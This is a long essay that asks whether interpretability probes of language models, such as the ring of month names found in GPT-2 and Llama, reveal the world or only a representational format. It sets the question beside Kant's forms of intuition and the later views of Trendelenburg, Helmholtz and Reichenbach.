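# Whether interpretability probes reveal a network's world or only its representational format

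## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training sets these numbers, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it works. Much of the field's work therefore consists of recording the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer and looking for patterns in them. Researchers often conclude from such a pattern that the network represents something, such as the latitude of a city, the position of a piece on a game board or the date of an event. They disagree about how much of such a finding comes from the city or the game board, and how much from the training material, the network's structure or the method of measurement.

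The months of the year make a good test case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) plotted the internal states for month names in GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger one from the French company Mistral. They reported that the months lay around a ring in calendar order, with December next to January, though no one had programmed this. Goodfire, an interpretability company, counts the ring in its essay *The World Inside Neural Networks* among many cases in which the inside of a network reflects the structure of the outer world. That may be right, but the ring could also come from how people write about months, from a tendency of this kind of network, or partly from how the researchers drew the plot.

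### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It computes this in layers. At each layer the model has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the text, and the next layer computes new activations from these. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 768 dimensions, much as two numbers give a point on a map. "The months lie on a circle" describes where such points are relative to one another.

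Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, which start out random. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text and contains no rules about months or cycles.

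To read a property off an activation, researchers use a probe: a small model that they train to predict the property from the network's activations while the network itself stays unchanged. The most common kind has the form

prediction = W × activation + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed offset. If the property is latitude, W has a single row, with one weight for each number in the activation. For the months, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe with two outputs, the coordinates of month number m on a circle: cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12). March belongs at (0, 1) and June at (−1, 0). Training picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to those targets. If the probe also does well on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable.

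A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. They train this model to rebuild activations from a few active items in a large learned dictionary. Engels and colleagues first found the ring in a cluster of such items. In an intervention, researchers change an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as predicted. In one common version, they take a value from a run on one input and put it into a run on another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call this an interchange intervention in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

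### Content and format

The number seven can be written as 7, as VII or, in binary, as 111. These have the same content, because they refer to the same number, but they differ in format, which is how the signs encode that content. Format affects how easy a number is to work with. In binary, you can double a number by writing a zero at the end (111 becomes 1110, which is fourteen), and the last digit alone shows whether the number is odd. Roman numerals allow neither shortcut. But the three identical digits in 111 are a property of the notation, so it would be a mistake to infer from them that seven consists of three equal parts.

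A network could likewise encode a month as a position on a ring, as a distance along a straight line, or as an entry in a lookup table where no two months are closer than any other two. It could also do more than one of these at once. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the month names lie on a ring, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model uses ordinary addition to calculate with months rather than moving around the ring. When asked "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as eight, adds six in a base-ten format, and turns fourteen into February in later layers. The most direct evidence came from an interchange intervention, which put the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition problem with different numbers. The model then printed the sum from the month question, 14 (or, oddly, 114), in over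 60% of cases, and it never printed a month.

### Three meanings of "the network's world"

People who say a network has a picture of the world may be talking about the external world, the data, or the distinctions the network itself draws.

In the external world, the year is a cycle because the Earth orbits the Sun, and the calendar divides that cycle into twelve months. This structure can reach a language model only through text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that training data inherits structure from the world it samples. Goodfire explains the months similarly, saying that neighbouring months appear in similar contexts and the network learns this pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, go further and derive the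 ring from counts of which words occur together.

The inheritance is imperfect, though. May is a month like any other, but in English text "may" is usually a verb. Karkada and colleagues left May out of one of their analyses. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, separated the month from the verb when they recovered the ring from a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. Nobody separates the two before training a language model. If a model's activation for "May" is in an odd place when the surrounding words give no clue, it may accurately reflect the text even though it represents the calendar poorly.

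The distinctions that a network draws can differ from both. If January is month 1, months 9 and 21 are both September. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations keep 9 and 21 apart at the layer where the model does its adding, so at that point in the computation the network distinguishes at least two Septembers where the calendar has one.

### Five sources of a positive result

Suppose a probe for the months of the year succeeds. Five things may have contributed: the world, the training data, the network's fixed biases, its learned biases, and the instrument. All five can affect the same result, and there is no reason to expect their effects to simply add up. The general problem is old. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant was asking which features of experience come from things and which from the mind.

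A language model learns about the world only through data, so it is hard to distinguish what it has learned about the world from what it has learned about patterns in the text. If its representations of the months form a ring in calendar order, the model may have learned something about the year, or only which words tend to appear together. To show that the ring reflects the world, a researcher needs cases in which the facts and the surface patterns of the text would predict different results.

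An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. A fixed bias is in place before training begins and comes from the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters). *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks trained to compress artificial "months" data through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. Some of the networks were purely linear, while others used a nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a middle layer two or three numbers wide, both kinds arranged the months in much the same way. At larger widths, such as eight, the arrangements differed because of the architecture, since the data were the same.

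A learned bias comes from earlier data and shapes what the network does with later data. Llama-3.1-8B is good at month sums that stay within a single year, but its accuracy was only 36.3% on a test set with totals up to 96. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained it further on the correct answers. The base-ten patterns in its activations became sharper, but patterns with other periods did not. A network with no earlier training on arithmetic might well have developed patterns with a period of twelve, the obvious period for months. Llama seems to have built on the addition it had already learned.

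Such acquired preferences can change with the prompt, so the calendar ring is better described as a default than as a fixed fact about the network. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models in the prompt that the months or weekdays now came in a scrambled order, then measured how closely the distances between activations matched each order. In the largest Gemma model they tested, which has 31 billion parameters, the correlation for months was 0.81 with the scrambled order and 0.05 with the calendar. Some smaller models kept the calendar order or failed to form the new one. For weekdays, the large model's activations still followed the ordinary week at the day's name, and followed the scrambled order only by the end of the sentence.

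The instrument Engels and colleagues used to draw their rings was principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. They showed the pair of directions in which the ring was clearest, which is reasonable but favours rings. To partly address this worry, they scored 1,000 clusters of dictionary items on how poorly each one splits into simpler one-dimensional parts. The months ranked 28th on this measure, which does not depend on circles.

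The method can also introduce patterns of its own. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) applies it to small patches cut from a picture and gets sine waves, even from a hand-drawn sketch. The waves arise because the patches could have come from anywhere in the image, and they have little to do with what it shows. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses the term "phantom oscillations" for wave patterns that the analysis can produce from data with no oscillation in it. Dyer and Kording (2023) argue in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that such methods optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the explanation that looks most natural. Two waves plotted against each other make a curve, so curves deserve some suspicion. I would not take that suspicion too far for the months, since a wave pattern alone does not explain why December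 ends up beside January. Karkada and colleagues find that historical years, which do not wrap around, form an open curve.

Researchers can also add structure after plotting the activations, for example by fitting a smooth curve through the network's seven weekday points and reading the stretch between Monday and Tuesday as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues had some evidence for this reading, because phrases like "very late on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested it in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. On this evidence, the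 network makes little use of the space between the days. Weekdays are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

### When a state represents something

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable. The claim that the network represents the property is stronger. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for representation, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they are a full definition.

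An old-fashioned thermostat meets all three conditions. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. When the room cools, the strip straightens, closes a switch and turns on the heating. The bend carries information because someone who could see only the strip could work out the temperature. This depends on the bend varying with temperature, so a strip stuck at one angle would carry no information. The thermostat also uses the information. If someone wedges the strip in place but leaves the wiring alone, the room gets too hot or too cold. The bend can also misrepresent the temperature. If there is a lamp next to the thermostat, the strip bends as it would in a warm room, even though the room is cold. Harding's test for this third condition is to correct the state and see whether performance improves. It does improve here, because moving the strip to the angle that fits the room's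 real temperature makes the heating come on as it should.

The plastic case of the same thermostat also expands in the heat. A probe trained on sufficiently precise measurements of the case's size would predict the temperature very well. But nothing in the device responds to the size of the case, so the case does not represent the temperature. Decodability alone is therefore not enough to show representation.

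When a lamp heats a thermostat's metal strip, the strip still registers its own temperature correctly but misrepresents the room's. We take the strip to represent the room because of what the thermostat is for. Geiger and colleagues describe a widely held view that a state's content depends on both what causes it and what it goes on to do. Choosing what a state represents is harder with language models, because an activation could be about the year or about the text, and the system's purpose, predicting text, does not obviously favour the year.

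The month ring in GPT-2 carries information, but there is little evidence that the model uses it. Engels and colleagues gave GPT-2 144 month sums and it got 10 right, when picking months at random would get about 12. The model may use the ring for some other purpose, but these sums give no evidence of that. Mistral 7B got 125 right. The researchers then replaced the ring position of the month in Mistral's prompt with that of another month, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the other month's answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did, which is good evidence that Mistral uses the ring. The intervention also deliberately produced a misrepresentation, because the prompt still named the original month. The experiment shows that later layers use the ring to identify the month in the question, but not that the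 model adds by going round the ring. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, at least, does not add this way.

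## Kant on what the mind contributes to experience

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) that space, time and a dozen very general concepts, such as cause, come from the mind and not from the objects we experience. He also concluded that things as they are apart from us are not in space or time at all, and that we can know almost nothing else about them. Many philosophers have accepted some version of the first claim and rejected the second.

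### Matter and form

Kant says knowledge comes from two capacities. Through sensibility, objects affect us and we receive representations of particular things, which he calls intuitions. Seeing the cup on the table is an intuition in this sense. Through understanding, we think about what we have received, using concepts such as "cup" that apply to many things. Kant writes in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that we need both: "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind."

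Kant then separates matter from form within what the senses deliver. The matter is whatever corresponds to sensation, such as a stone's colour and hardness. The form lets us order sensations, so that one patch of grey is to the left of another, or one sound comes after another. He separates them because the order in which we place our sensations can't itself be a sensation. If you take away from your perception of a stone what you think about it (that it is a substance and exerts a force) and then the qualities you see or feel, you are left with its size and shape. These belong to the form, which Kant says lies ready in the mind *a priori*, or independently of experience. Space is the form in which we perceive things outside us, and time is the form in which we perceive our own mental states and, through them, everything else.

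Form, in Kant's sense, is different from representational format. Form is part of what we experience, because a stone appears to be somewhere and to have a shape. Two animals could both experience things in space while their brains encoded positions in quite different formats.

### Why we could not have learned space

Kant's first argument in the Transcendental Aesthetic, the chapter of the *Critique* on sensibility, is that a child could not learn about space by noticing that some things lie beside others. To notice this, she would already have to represent the things as being in different places and outside herself, which is to represent them in space. The argument works well against anyone who thinks that we begin with sensations that have no location and later discover spatial relations among them. It is less effective against the view that a child's sense of space and her experience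 of objects develop together. Critics also object that the same reasoning would make red *a priori*, which nobody believes, since we can't notice that things are red without being able to represent red. Kant would reply that red is one quality among many, whereas without space we could not represent things as outside us at all.

Kant adds that we can think of space with nothing in it but can't represent there being no space. This is a claim about what we can imagine, and a lifetime of habit might explain that limit just as well.

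Kant also argues that our original representation of space is an intuition of a single thing, not a concept that we abstracted from examples. The concept "dog" covers many separate animals, and you can acquire it by meeting them one at a time. But there is only one space, and what we call "spaces" are regions that we mark off within it, so the whole comes before the parts. We also represent space as having no limit.

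Kant relies most on geometry. We are sure that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, even in triangles no one has measured. From experience we could learn only that nobody has found an exception yet. We can't get the result by analysing concepts either. Kant's example is the proposition that two straight lines cannot enclose an area. The concepts of "straight" and "two" don't contain this, so we have to draw the lines, at least in imagination. Kant calls such knowledge synthetic *a priori* because it goes beyond what the concepts contain but doesn't rest on experience. He argues that we can learn about a triangular field from a figure drawn in imagination because the space in which we draw the figure is the same form in which any field must appear to us.

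Kant's explanation is ingenious, but it depends on geometry being necessary knowledge of the space around us. Whether that space is Euclidean is now a question for physics, which is one reason some later philosophers treated Kant's forms of intuition as revisable.

### The categories, and cause in particular

The understanding has forms too, which Kant calls categories. He looks for them in logic, listing twelve ways of putting a judgment together and pairing each with a concept that we need in order to think of any object.

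| Group | Forms of judgment | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | universal, particular, singular | unity, plurality, totality |
| Quality | affirmative, negative, infinite | reality, negation, limitation |
| Relation | categorical, hypothetical, disjunctive | substance and property, cause and effect, reciprocal action |
| Modality | problematic, assertoric, apodeictic | possibility, existence, necessity |

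A hypothetical judgment has the form "if this, then that", and the matching category is cause and effect. Kant argues for this category in a chapter called the *Second Analogy*, by comparing how we perceive a house and a ship. When you look over a house from roof to cellar, your perceptions come one after another, but you don't conclude that the roof existed before the cellar. When you watch a ship drift downstream, your perceptions also come one after another, but you do conclude that the ship was first higher up the river and then lower down.

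Succession alone can't explain the difference, because both sets of perceptions are successive. You can't check them against time itself either, since nobody perceives time apart from the things in it. Kant's explanation is that you could have seen the cellar of the house first, but you could not have seen the ship downstream first. Treating an order as fixed in this way means thinking of the later state as following from something earlier according to a rule, which is what Kant means by thinking of it as an effect. So anyone who perceives an event has already used the concept of cause. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had held that we get this concept from seeing similar events follow one another many times. If Kant is right, Hume's explanation presupposes the concept, because seeing one event follow another already requires it.

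The cause could be the current rather than the ship's earlier position. A cause also need not come before its effect in time. A lead ball resting on a cushion makes a hollow for as long as it lies there, and we can still tell that the ball is the cause, because putting it down produces a hollow, whereas a hollow does not produce a ball. We can't work out what causes what from the category alone. Kant says elsewhere in the *Critique* that we have to learn particular laws from experience, so when water freezes, we know in advance only that something made it freeze.

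Lecture notes from UC Davis point out that Kant's principle could mean that every change has a cause or, more strongly, that every change is caused according to a law. Kant tries to prove the stronger claim. P. F. Strawson, a twentieth-century British philosopher, thought that Kant's proof confused two necessities. If a ship moves downstream in plain view, you have to see it upstream before you see it downstream, but it doesn't follow that the ship had to move downstream. Kant's defenders reply that Kant was asking what it takes to represent an order as belonging to the ship and not just to the observer. This is a better reading of the argument, but it leaves Kant with the more modest conclusion that we have to think in terms of causes to represent events at all.

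### Does a form of the mind belong only to the mind?

Kant argues that space is the form of our intuition, and infers that it is neither a property of things in themselves nor a relation between them. A thing in itself is a thing as it is independently of how we perceive it. His reason is that nobody can intuit a property of a thing before the thing is there, whereas we do intuit space before any object. Everything we can experience outside us is still really in space, and a ruler measures real lengths, so he is not calling bodies illusions. But he thinks that if we leave human sensibility out of account, the representation of space "stands for nothing whatsoever".

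The best-known objection to this step is the "neglected alternative", which says that space could be both a form of our minds and a feature of things in themselves. A black-and-white camera makes a grey picture of whatever you point it at, so the grey in a photograph of an elephant comes from the camera. The elephant is grey all the same. (Kant warns against explaining his view of space by comparison with colours, which he thinks depend on our particular sense organs, but the logical point would be the same with any other property.)

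The objection goes back to reviews of Kant in the 1780s, especially those by H. A. Pistorius, but it is usually named after the German philosopher Friedrich Adolf Trendelenburg. Specht, in *F.A. Trendelenburg and the Neglected Alternative*, describes how Trendelenburg went through Kant's arguments about space one at a time. He granted that each might show that space is a condition we bring to experience, but found nothing in any of them to show that it is only that. The 1862 edition of his book started a bitter feud with the philosopher Kuno Fischer, which produced works such as *Anti-Trendelenburg*.

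Kant partly addressed the possibility that space belongs to things in themselves as well as to our minds. In the *Critique*, he argues against the two usual accounts of space as something real. One treats space as an infinite container that would exist even if it were empty, which he finds absurd. The other treats it as a set of relations that we abstract from experience, and he objects that geometry would then lose its certainty. If these are the only accounts and both fail, space can't belong to things in themselves, whatever part it plays in our minds. But Trendelenburg offered a third account, in which motion exists both in thought and in the world and generates space in each.

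A second reply again appeals to geometry. Guyer (2004), in the encyclopedia entry *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, reads Kant as excluding the alternative on purpose. If things in themselves were also spatial, geometry would be necessarily true of our representations but might be only contingently true of the things. Kant rules this out because he assumes that geometry is necessary wherever it is true. Guyer thinks the assumption is dubious, and the elephant example illustrates why, since every picture from that camera has to be grey but the elephant itself could have been born white. Trendelenburg, and later Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, also objected that if the truths of geometry depend on how human beings are constituted, a change in our constitution could make them false. Kant can't easily dismiss this objection, because he admits that he cannot explain why space and time are the only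 forms of our intuition.

Kantians can also say that being in space is by its nature a relation to perceivers like us, much as being poisonous is a relation to an organism and not a property a thing has in itself. This answers the objection as it stands, but the critic can then ask whether things in themselves have an order that matches the spatial order we perceive. No argument in the Aesthetic clearly shows that they don't. In *Subject-Dependence and Trendelenburg’s Gap*, Rosefeldt states the objection as the charge that Kant has shown only that we can never know whether things in themselves are spatial. That seems to be about as much as Kant's arguments from form can support.

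### One world or two

The objection's importance depends on what Kant meant by things in themselves, which scholars have disputed since 1781. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* says that probably no major question of Kant interpretation has less consensus.

On the two-world reading, appearances and things in themselves are different objects. The table you see exists at least partly because people have experiences of a certain kind, and something else, which we never perceive as it is, gives rise to those experiences. In 1782, in the first published review of the *Critique*, Christian Garve and J. G. H. Feder infuriated Kant by taking him to be saying much the same as George Berkeley, who thought that bodies were collections of ideas.

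F. H. Jacobi raised a problem that defenders of this reading have never fully solved. Kant says that objects affect our senses. If these objects are things in themselves, Kant is applying the concept of cause where he says it can give us no knowledge. If they are appearances, then an object such as a table helps to cause the experiences that its own existence depends on. Kant can reply to the first half of the problem that we may *think* of things in themselves as causes without *knowing* anything about them. But he seems to assert that they do affect us, and he needs a reason for saying so.

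On the two-aspect reading, there is only one set of objects, which we can consider in two ways. Henry Allison, its most influential defender in English, takes "things in themselves are not spatial" to be about things considered without regard to our particular way of perceiving. James Van Cleve objected that considering him apart from his shoes doesn't make him barefoot. Allison can avoid this objection by claiming only that when we consider objects so abstractly, we are not considering them as spatial. But that would be true even if every possible object were in space. Trendelenburg's neglected alternative is then little threat to Kant's argument, but only because Kant is no longer denying that things in themselves could also be spatial.

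Rae Langton's more ambitious version (1998) distinguishes a thing's intrinsic properties, which it has regardless of what else exists, from its relations to other things, and holds that we are ignorant only of the intrinsic properties. The *Critique* offers good support for this. Kant says there that outer sense gives us "nothing but mere relations", such as places, changes of place and the forces that govern them, and that we can't know a thing in itself through these. Langton's reading also removes an old difficulty, which is that Kant says we know nothing of things in themselves but also says they are not spatial. If being spatial is a relational property, we can know that it isn't intrinsic without knowing what the intrinsic properties are.

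Kant also says that space is not a *relation* between things in themselves, which is a problem for Langton's reading. She replied in 2011 that he means only relations that depend entirely on the intrinsic properties of the things related, as being taller than someone depends on two people's heights. That is possible, although Kant doesn't say so. Her reading also makes space seem much less like something the mind contributes, and the Aesthetic is mostly about what the mind contributes.

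### Where the forms come from

Kant denied that we are born with ideas of space and cause. In 1790 he replied to Johann August Eberhard, a follower of Leibniz who had claimed that whatever was sound in the *Critique* was already in Leibniz. Kant wrote that the book admits "absolutely no implanted or innate representations" and regards all representations as acquired. The forms come to us by what he called original acquisition. *Eine Studie zum kritischen Begriff „a priori“ als ein Sachverhalt* (2010) notes that he took the term from natural law, where it means coming to own something that belonged to nobody before, as opposed to buying or inheriting it. Similarly, we don't take the representation of space from objects, and we don't have it at birth. The mind produces it when sensations first give it something to order. Only the ground of this is innate, a constitution that leads the mind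 to order its sensations in this way and no other.

In the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant makes the same point by comparing theories of knowledge to theories of how living things arise, as Sandford explains in *Spontaneous generation*. Deriving the categories from experience would be like spontaneous generation, the supposed birth of living things from lifeless matter. Saying that God planted them in us, already adjusted to fit the laws of nature, would be like preformation, the theory that an organism exists ready-made in the germ and only has to grow. Kant preferred epigenesis, the theory that an organism develops a structure that was not there before.

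Whether this separates Kant from Leibniz is debatable. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules, so he didn't think babies have finished ideas either. If "innate" only means that we are disposed to form an idea when experience prompts us, the categories are innate for both of them. Kant's view therefore still requires something innate, even though he didn't think we are born with finished ideas.

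Kant objected to preformation mainly because it would make necessity a fact about us. If God had merely built us to connect events as causes and effects, we could say only that we are unable to think otherwise, not that the effect really follows from the cause. This, he writes, "is exactly what the sceptic most desires".

### Stroud's objection

In a 1968 article, Barry Stroud raised a similar worry about transcendental arguments. These arguments start from something the sceptic can hardly deny, such as that we have experience of a certain kind, and claim that something else must be true for this to be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* notes that Kant seldom used the term, though his "transcendental deductions" and "transcendental proofs" are roughly arguments of this kind. According to the encyclopedia's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments*, the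 condition in Kant's own arguments is often necessary only in the sense that nothing else could explain the starting point.

Stroud objects that the sceptic can accept every step of the transcendental argument and still doubt that objects go on existing when nobody perceives them. Perhaps we couldn't have such experience unless we *believed* that they do, but it would be enough for us to believe it, or for things to look as if it were true. To get from the belief to the fact, we would need an extra principle, for example that a claim has no meaning unless we can find out whether it is true. But that principle would be enough to answer the sceptic, so the transcendental argument would be unnecessary.

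The objection is most damaging to philosophers such as Strawson, who wanted to keep Kant's arguments without his idealism. Kant himself can answer it, because he claims to prove only that causes govern *appearances*. Appearances are objects as we must experience them, so whatever we must think about them is true of them. This answer is available only to people who accept his idealism.

### Kant's perceiver and the person with a probe

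Someone who studies the ring of months in a language model is in a better position than Kant's perceiver. She can choose the prompts, record the activations and check what she finds against a calendar. Kant's perceiver has no similar check, because he can't set aside his own form of intuition and compare things with and without it.

For her, the neglected alternative is an ordinary hypothesis that she can test. This kind of network might tend to arrange things in rings, and the year is a cycle anyway. Showing that the network's design contributed to the ring wouldn't show that the ring misrepresents the calendar, and the ring could match the calendar even if the network didn't get the ring from it. To test where the ring came from, she could train the same design on text about an invented year that has a first and last month and never starts again. If the months still formed a ring, a cyclical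 year in the text could hardly be the explanation. The experiment, which Kant could not have run on human beings, applies his idea that form stays the same while matter varies.

A researcher probing a network does have to use her own concepts. She decides to look for months, numbers them from one to twelve, and sets the probe to predict points on a circle. Kant would add that the calendar and the computer are only appearances to her. But that applies equally to thermometers, so it is no special reason to distrust probes. Kant also allows a more ordinary distinction between appearance and reality. In his example, we can call a rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the thing in itself, provided we mean this in a physical sense, even though the raindrops are also appearances in his deeper sense. Whether a network's ring comes from the world is a question about this ordinary distinction, so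 his claim that we can't know things in themselves has no bearing on it.

Stroud's objection is stronger here. A researcher may be unable to make sense of a model's answers unless she supposes that it represents the months. That tells her what her explanation needs, but the model might still be doing something else. Unlike the philosopher arguing with a sceptic, though, she can test her supposition with an intervention.

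Kant's idea of original acquisition applies fairly well to networks. Before training, when a network's parameters are random, there is no reason to expect a ring, and the text doesn't contain one ready to copy. The ring develops during training, and its form depends partly on how the network was set up. So "built in" and "copied from the data" are not the only possible explanations of the ring. An important difference is that Kant thought nobody could explain why we have the forms we do, whereas engineers chose the network's architecture and can choose another. They can also study how earlier training affects later learning.

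Kant's claims of necessity do not carry over to neural networks. He argued that *any* experience we could have must involve space, time and the categories. A ring of months in one model shows only how that model adds months, since a lookup table could add them too. Kant's argument for the categories also starts from self-consciousness. He argued that I must be able to attach "I think" to each of my representations, and that this requires me to combine them in certain ways. A researcher who probes a network has no such premise, so she can't deduce that the network must represent causes and has to investigate whether it does.

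Finding the months arranged in a ring inside a network identifies a representational format. It doesn't settle Kant's question about form, which would be whether the network represents the months as coming one after another in time. A model could use positions on the ring to tell twelve words apart without representing any of them as earlier or later.

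## Later views on whether the forms of knowledge can change

Kant thought that experience could never correct the forms of the mind, because we can't have experience without them. Most people who took up the question after him thought that at least some of these forms could change. They had to explain how something that shapes experience could also come from it or change in response to it.

### Helmholtz on sensations as signs

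The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz concluded in *The Facts in Perception*, an 1878 address in Berlin, that sensations are signs of their causes and not images of them. He reasoned from how the nerves work. If you press on your closed eye, you see light, because the optic nerve produces sensations of light no matter what excites it. The same radiation that looks bright to the eye feels warm on the skin.

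An image has to resemble its object in some way, as a statue has the shape of a person. A sign doesn't have to resemble anything, as long as the same cause in the same circumstances always produces the same sign. Helmholtz's example is a kind of berry that develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens. Anyone who eats these berries will find that the red colour and the sweet taste go together. The taste is nothing like a sugar molecule, but the connection between the two sensations matches a connection in the berries. Helmholtz thought that this lawful order was all we could know of the world, and that it was enough for science. (The mathematician Max Newman later objected that knowledge of structure alone amounts to very little.)

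Even on Helmholtz's account, signs don't match their causes perfectly. Different signs always indicate different causes, but the same sign can have several causes. For example, red light mixed with greenish blue looks white, and so does yellow mixed with ultramarine, although the mixtures are physically different.

Helmholtz agreed with Kant that space is a form of intuition, but he thought we learn to perceive things in space by moving. When you turn your head, your view changes and your memories don't, and when you turn back, the old view returns. He took "spatial" to mean whatever we can alter in this way. His opponents thought spatial perception was too quick and effortless to be learned. He replied that we understand our mother tongue just as effortlessly, yet we must have learned it, since a German child raised among French speakers doesn't understand German. The comparison shows that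 a learned ability can feel innate, but not that spatial perception is learned. Helmholtz admitted he could not explain how some newly hatched animals find their way around at once.

He also separated the form of space from the axioms of geometry. We see everything as patches of colour in a visual field, but this doesn't determine which colours will appear. Similarly, even if we have to perceive things in space, Euclid's axioms may not be true of that space, so we have to test them. He thought we could not test the law of causality in this way, because any argument that nature will be regular in the future since it was in the past already assumes the law. Our only guarantee is that relying on it has worked.

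### Reichenbach's two meanings of "a priori"

Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, describes gravity using non-Euclidean geometry. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out what this meant for Kant in a 1920 book, translated as *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (Reichenbach, 1965). He argued that Kant had used "a priori" in two senses, to mean both necessarily true for all time and constitutive, or helping to define what counts as an object of knowledge. Kant thought that constitutive principles had to be permanent. Reichenbach agreed that some principles are constitutive but rejected the idea that they are permanent.

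The way physicists connect equations with things shows what a constitutive principle does. A mathematician pairing two sets of points can identify the points in each set beforehand, but a physicist can't identify a metal rod's length beforehand, because the rod has a length only given many equations and rules for interpreting instrument readings. Reichenbach called the most general of these rules principles of coordination, and distinguished them from ordinary laws, which relate quantities that we have already defined. Boyle's law, for example, is an ordinary law that relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. The assumption that slightly scattered readings all measure one constant is a principle of coordination, because without it the law would have no constant to describe.

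Kant's defenders could say that no measurement can refute a principle that all measurement depends on. Reichenbach answered that a system of such principles can still fail, because in a successful system different ways of measuring a quantity give the same number. If a theory predicts that the Sun bends starlight by 1.7 seconds of arc and the photographs show 10, something in the system has to change, even if astronomers used the same principles to get both numbers.

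Reichenbach thought this had happened twice. Special relativity showed that six principles could not all be true given the experimental results. They included absolute time, the rule that nothing acts at a distance, and what he called normal induction, the practice of drawing the most probable curve through the data. General relativity produced a second conflict, between Euclidean geometry, six other principles, and the observation that gravitational and inertial mass are equal.

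In either case, a physicist could avoid the conflict by giving up normal induction. Reichenbach used Boyle's law to illustrate the problem with doing so. Suppose a gas has a volume of 8 litres at a pressure of 1 atmosphere, 4 litres at 2 atmospheres and 2 litres at 4. Pressure times volume is 8 every time, while pressure times volume *squared* is 64, 32 and 16. Someone could still insist that the second quantity is the real constant by blaming the apparatus and throwing out the worst readings. But if experimenters may do this whenever they like, they have no reason to expect different measurements of one quantity to agree, and the system of principles was useful because such measurements agreed.

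### Measuring with the old geometry

Using measurements to refute Euclidean geometry seems circular, because scientists built and read their instruments using that geometry. Reichenbach answered that the old principles can be good approximations in the conditions where we use them.

Astronomers test general relativity by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight. They photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse and compare their positions with those in photographs taken when the Sun is elsewhere in the sky. To calculate the positions, they assume that light travels in straight lines inside the telescope. They find that light grazing the Sun bends by about 1.7 seconds of arc. If general relativity is right, light bends inside the telescope too. But most of the bending near the Sun builds up over hundreds of thousands of kilometres, and the telescope is a few metres long and much farther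 from the Sun. We can use general relativity to calculate that the assumption of straight lines made no noticeable difference to the result.

The method depends on the old principles being nearly right at some scale. If Euclidean geometry had been badly wrong inside telescopes, astronomers could not have used it to reach a better theory. Reichenbach did not expect the new principles to last forever. He thought physicists might one day have to give up even the requirement that every measurement of a quantity yield a single value, and he saw hints of this in quantum theory.

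This led Reichenbach to look for the mind's contribution in what we are free to choose, rather than in what could never change, as Kant had. In general relativity, for example, we can label points in space and time with any coordinates we like, but once we have chosen them, the ten numbers at each point that fix distances and durations are no longer up to us. The curvature we describe with these coordinates therefore belongs to the physical world, even though the choice of coordinates is ours.

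Reichenbach later conceded that a determined Kantian could keep Euclidean geometry, but only by giving up the normal principle of causality, which was another of Kant's a priori principles. Berkovski (2011), in *Reichenbach and Weyl on apriority and mathematical applicability*, argues that Reichenbach's position is at bottom conventionalist, meaning that we adopt the principles by agreement. This is a fair description of the choice between giving up geometry or causality, but a less fair one of the conflict itself, because nobody chose the result that forced physicists to give something up.

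### Principles we choose

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that a priori principles are always ours to choose. In *A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori* (Lewis, 1923), he wrote that a mouse that disappears where there is no hole is not a real mouse. We use this rule to decide which mice are real, so an apparent exception counts as an illusion and can't refute it. But we could abandon the rule if it stopped being useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* describes such concepts as products of our social heritage and interests. On this view, experience can give us a reason to replace a principle without showing that it was false.

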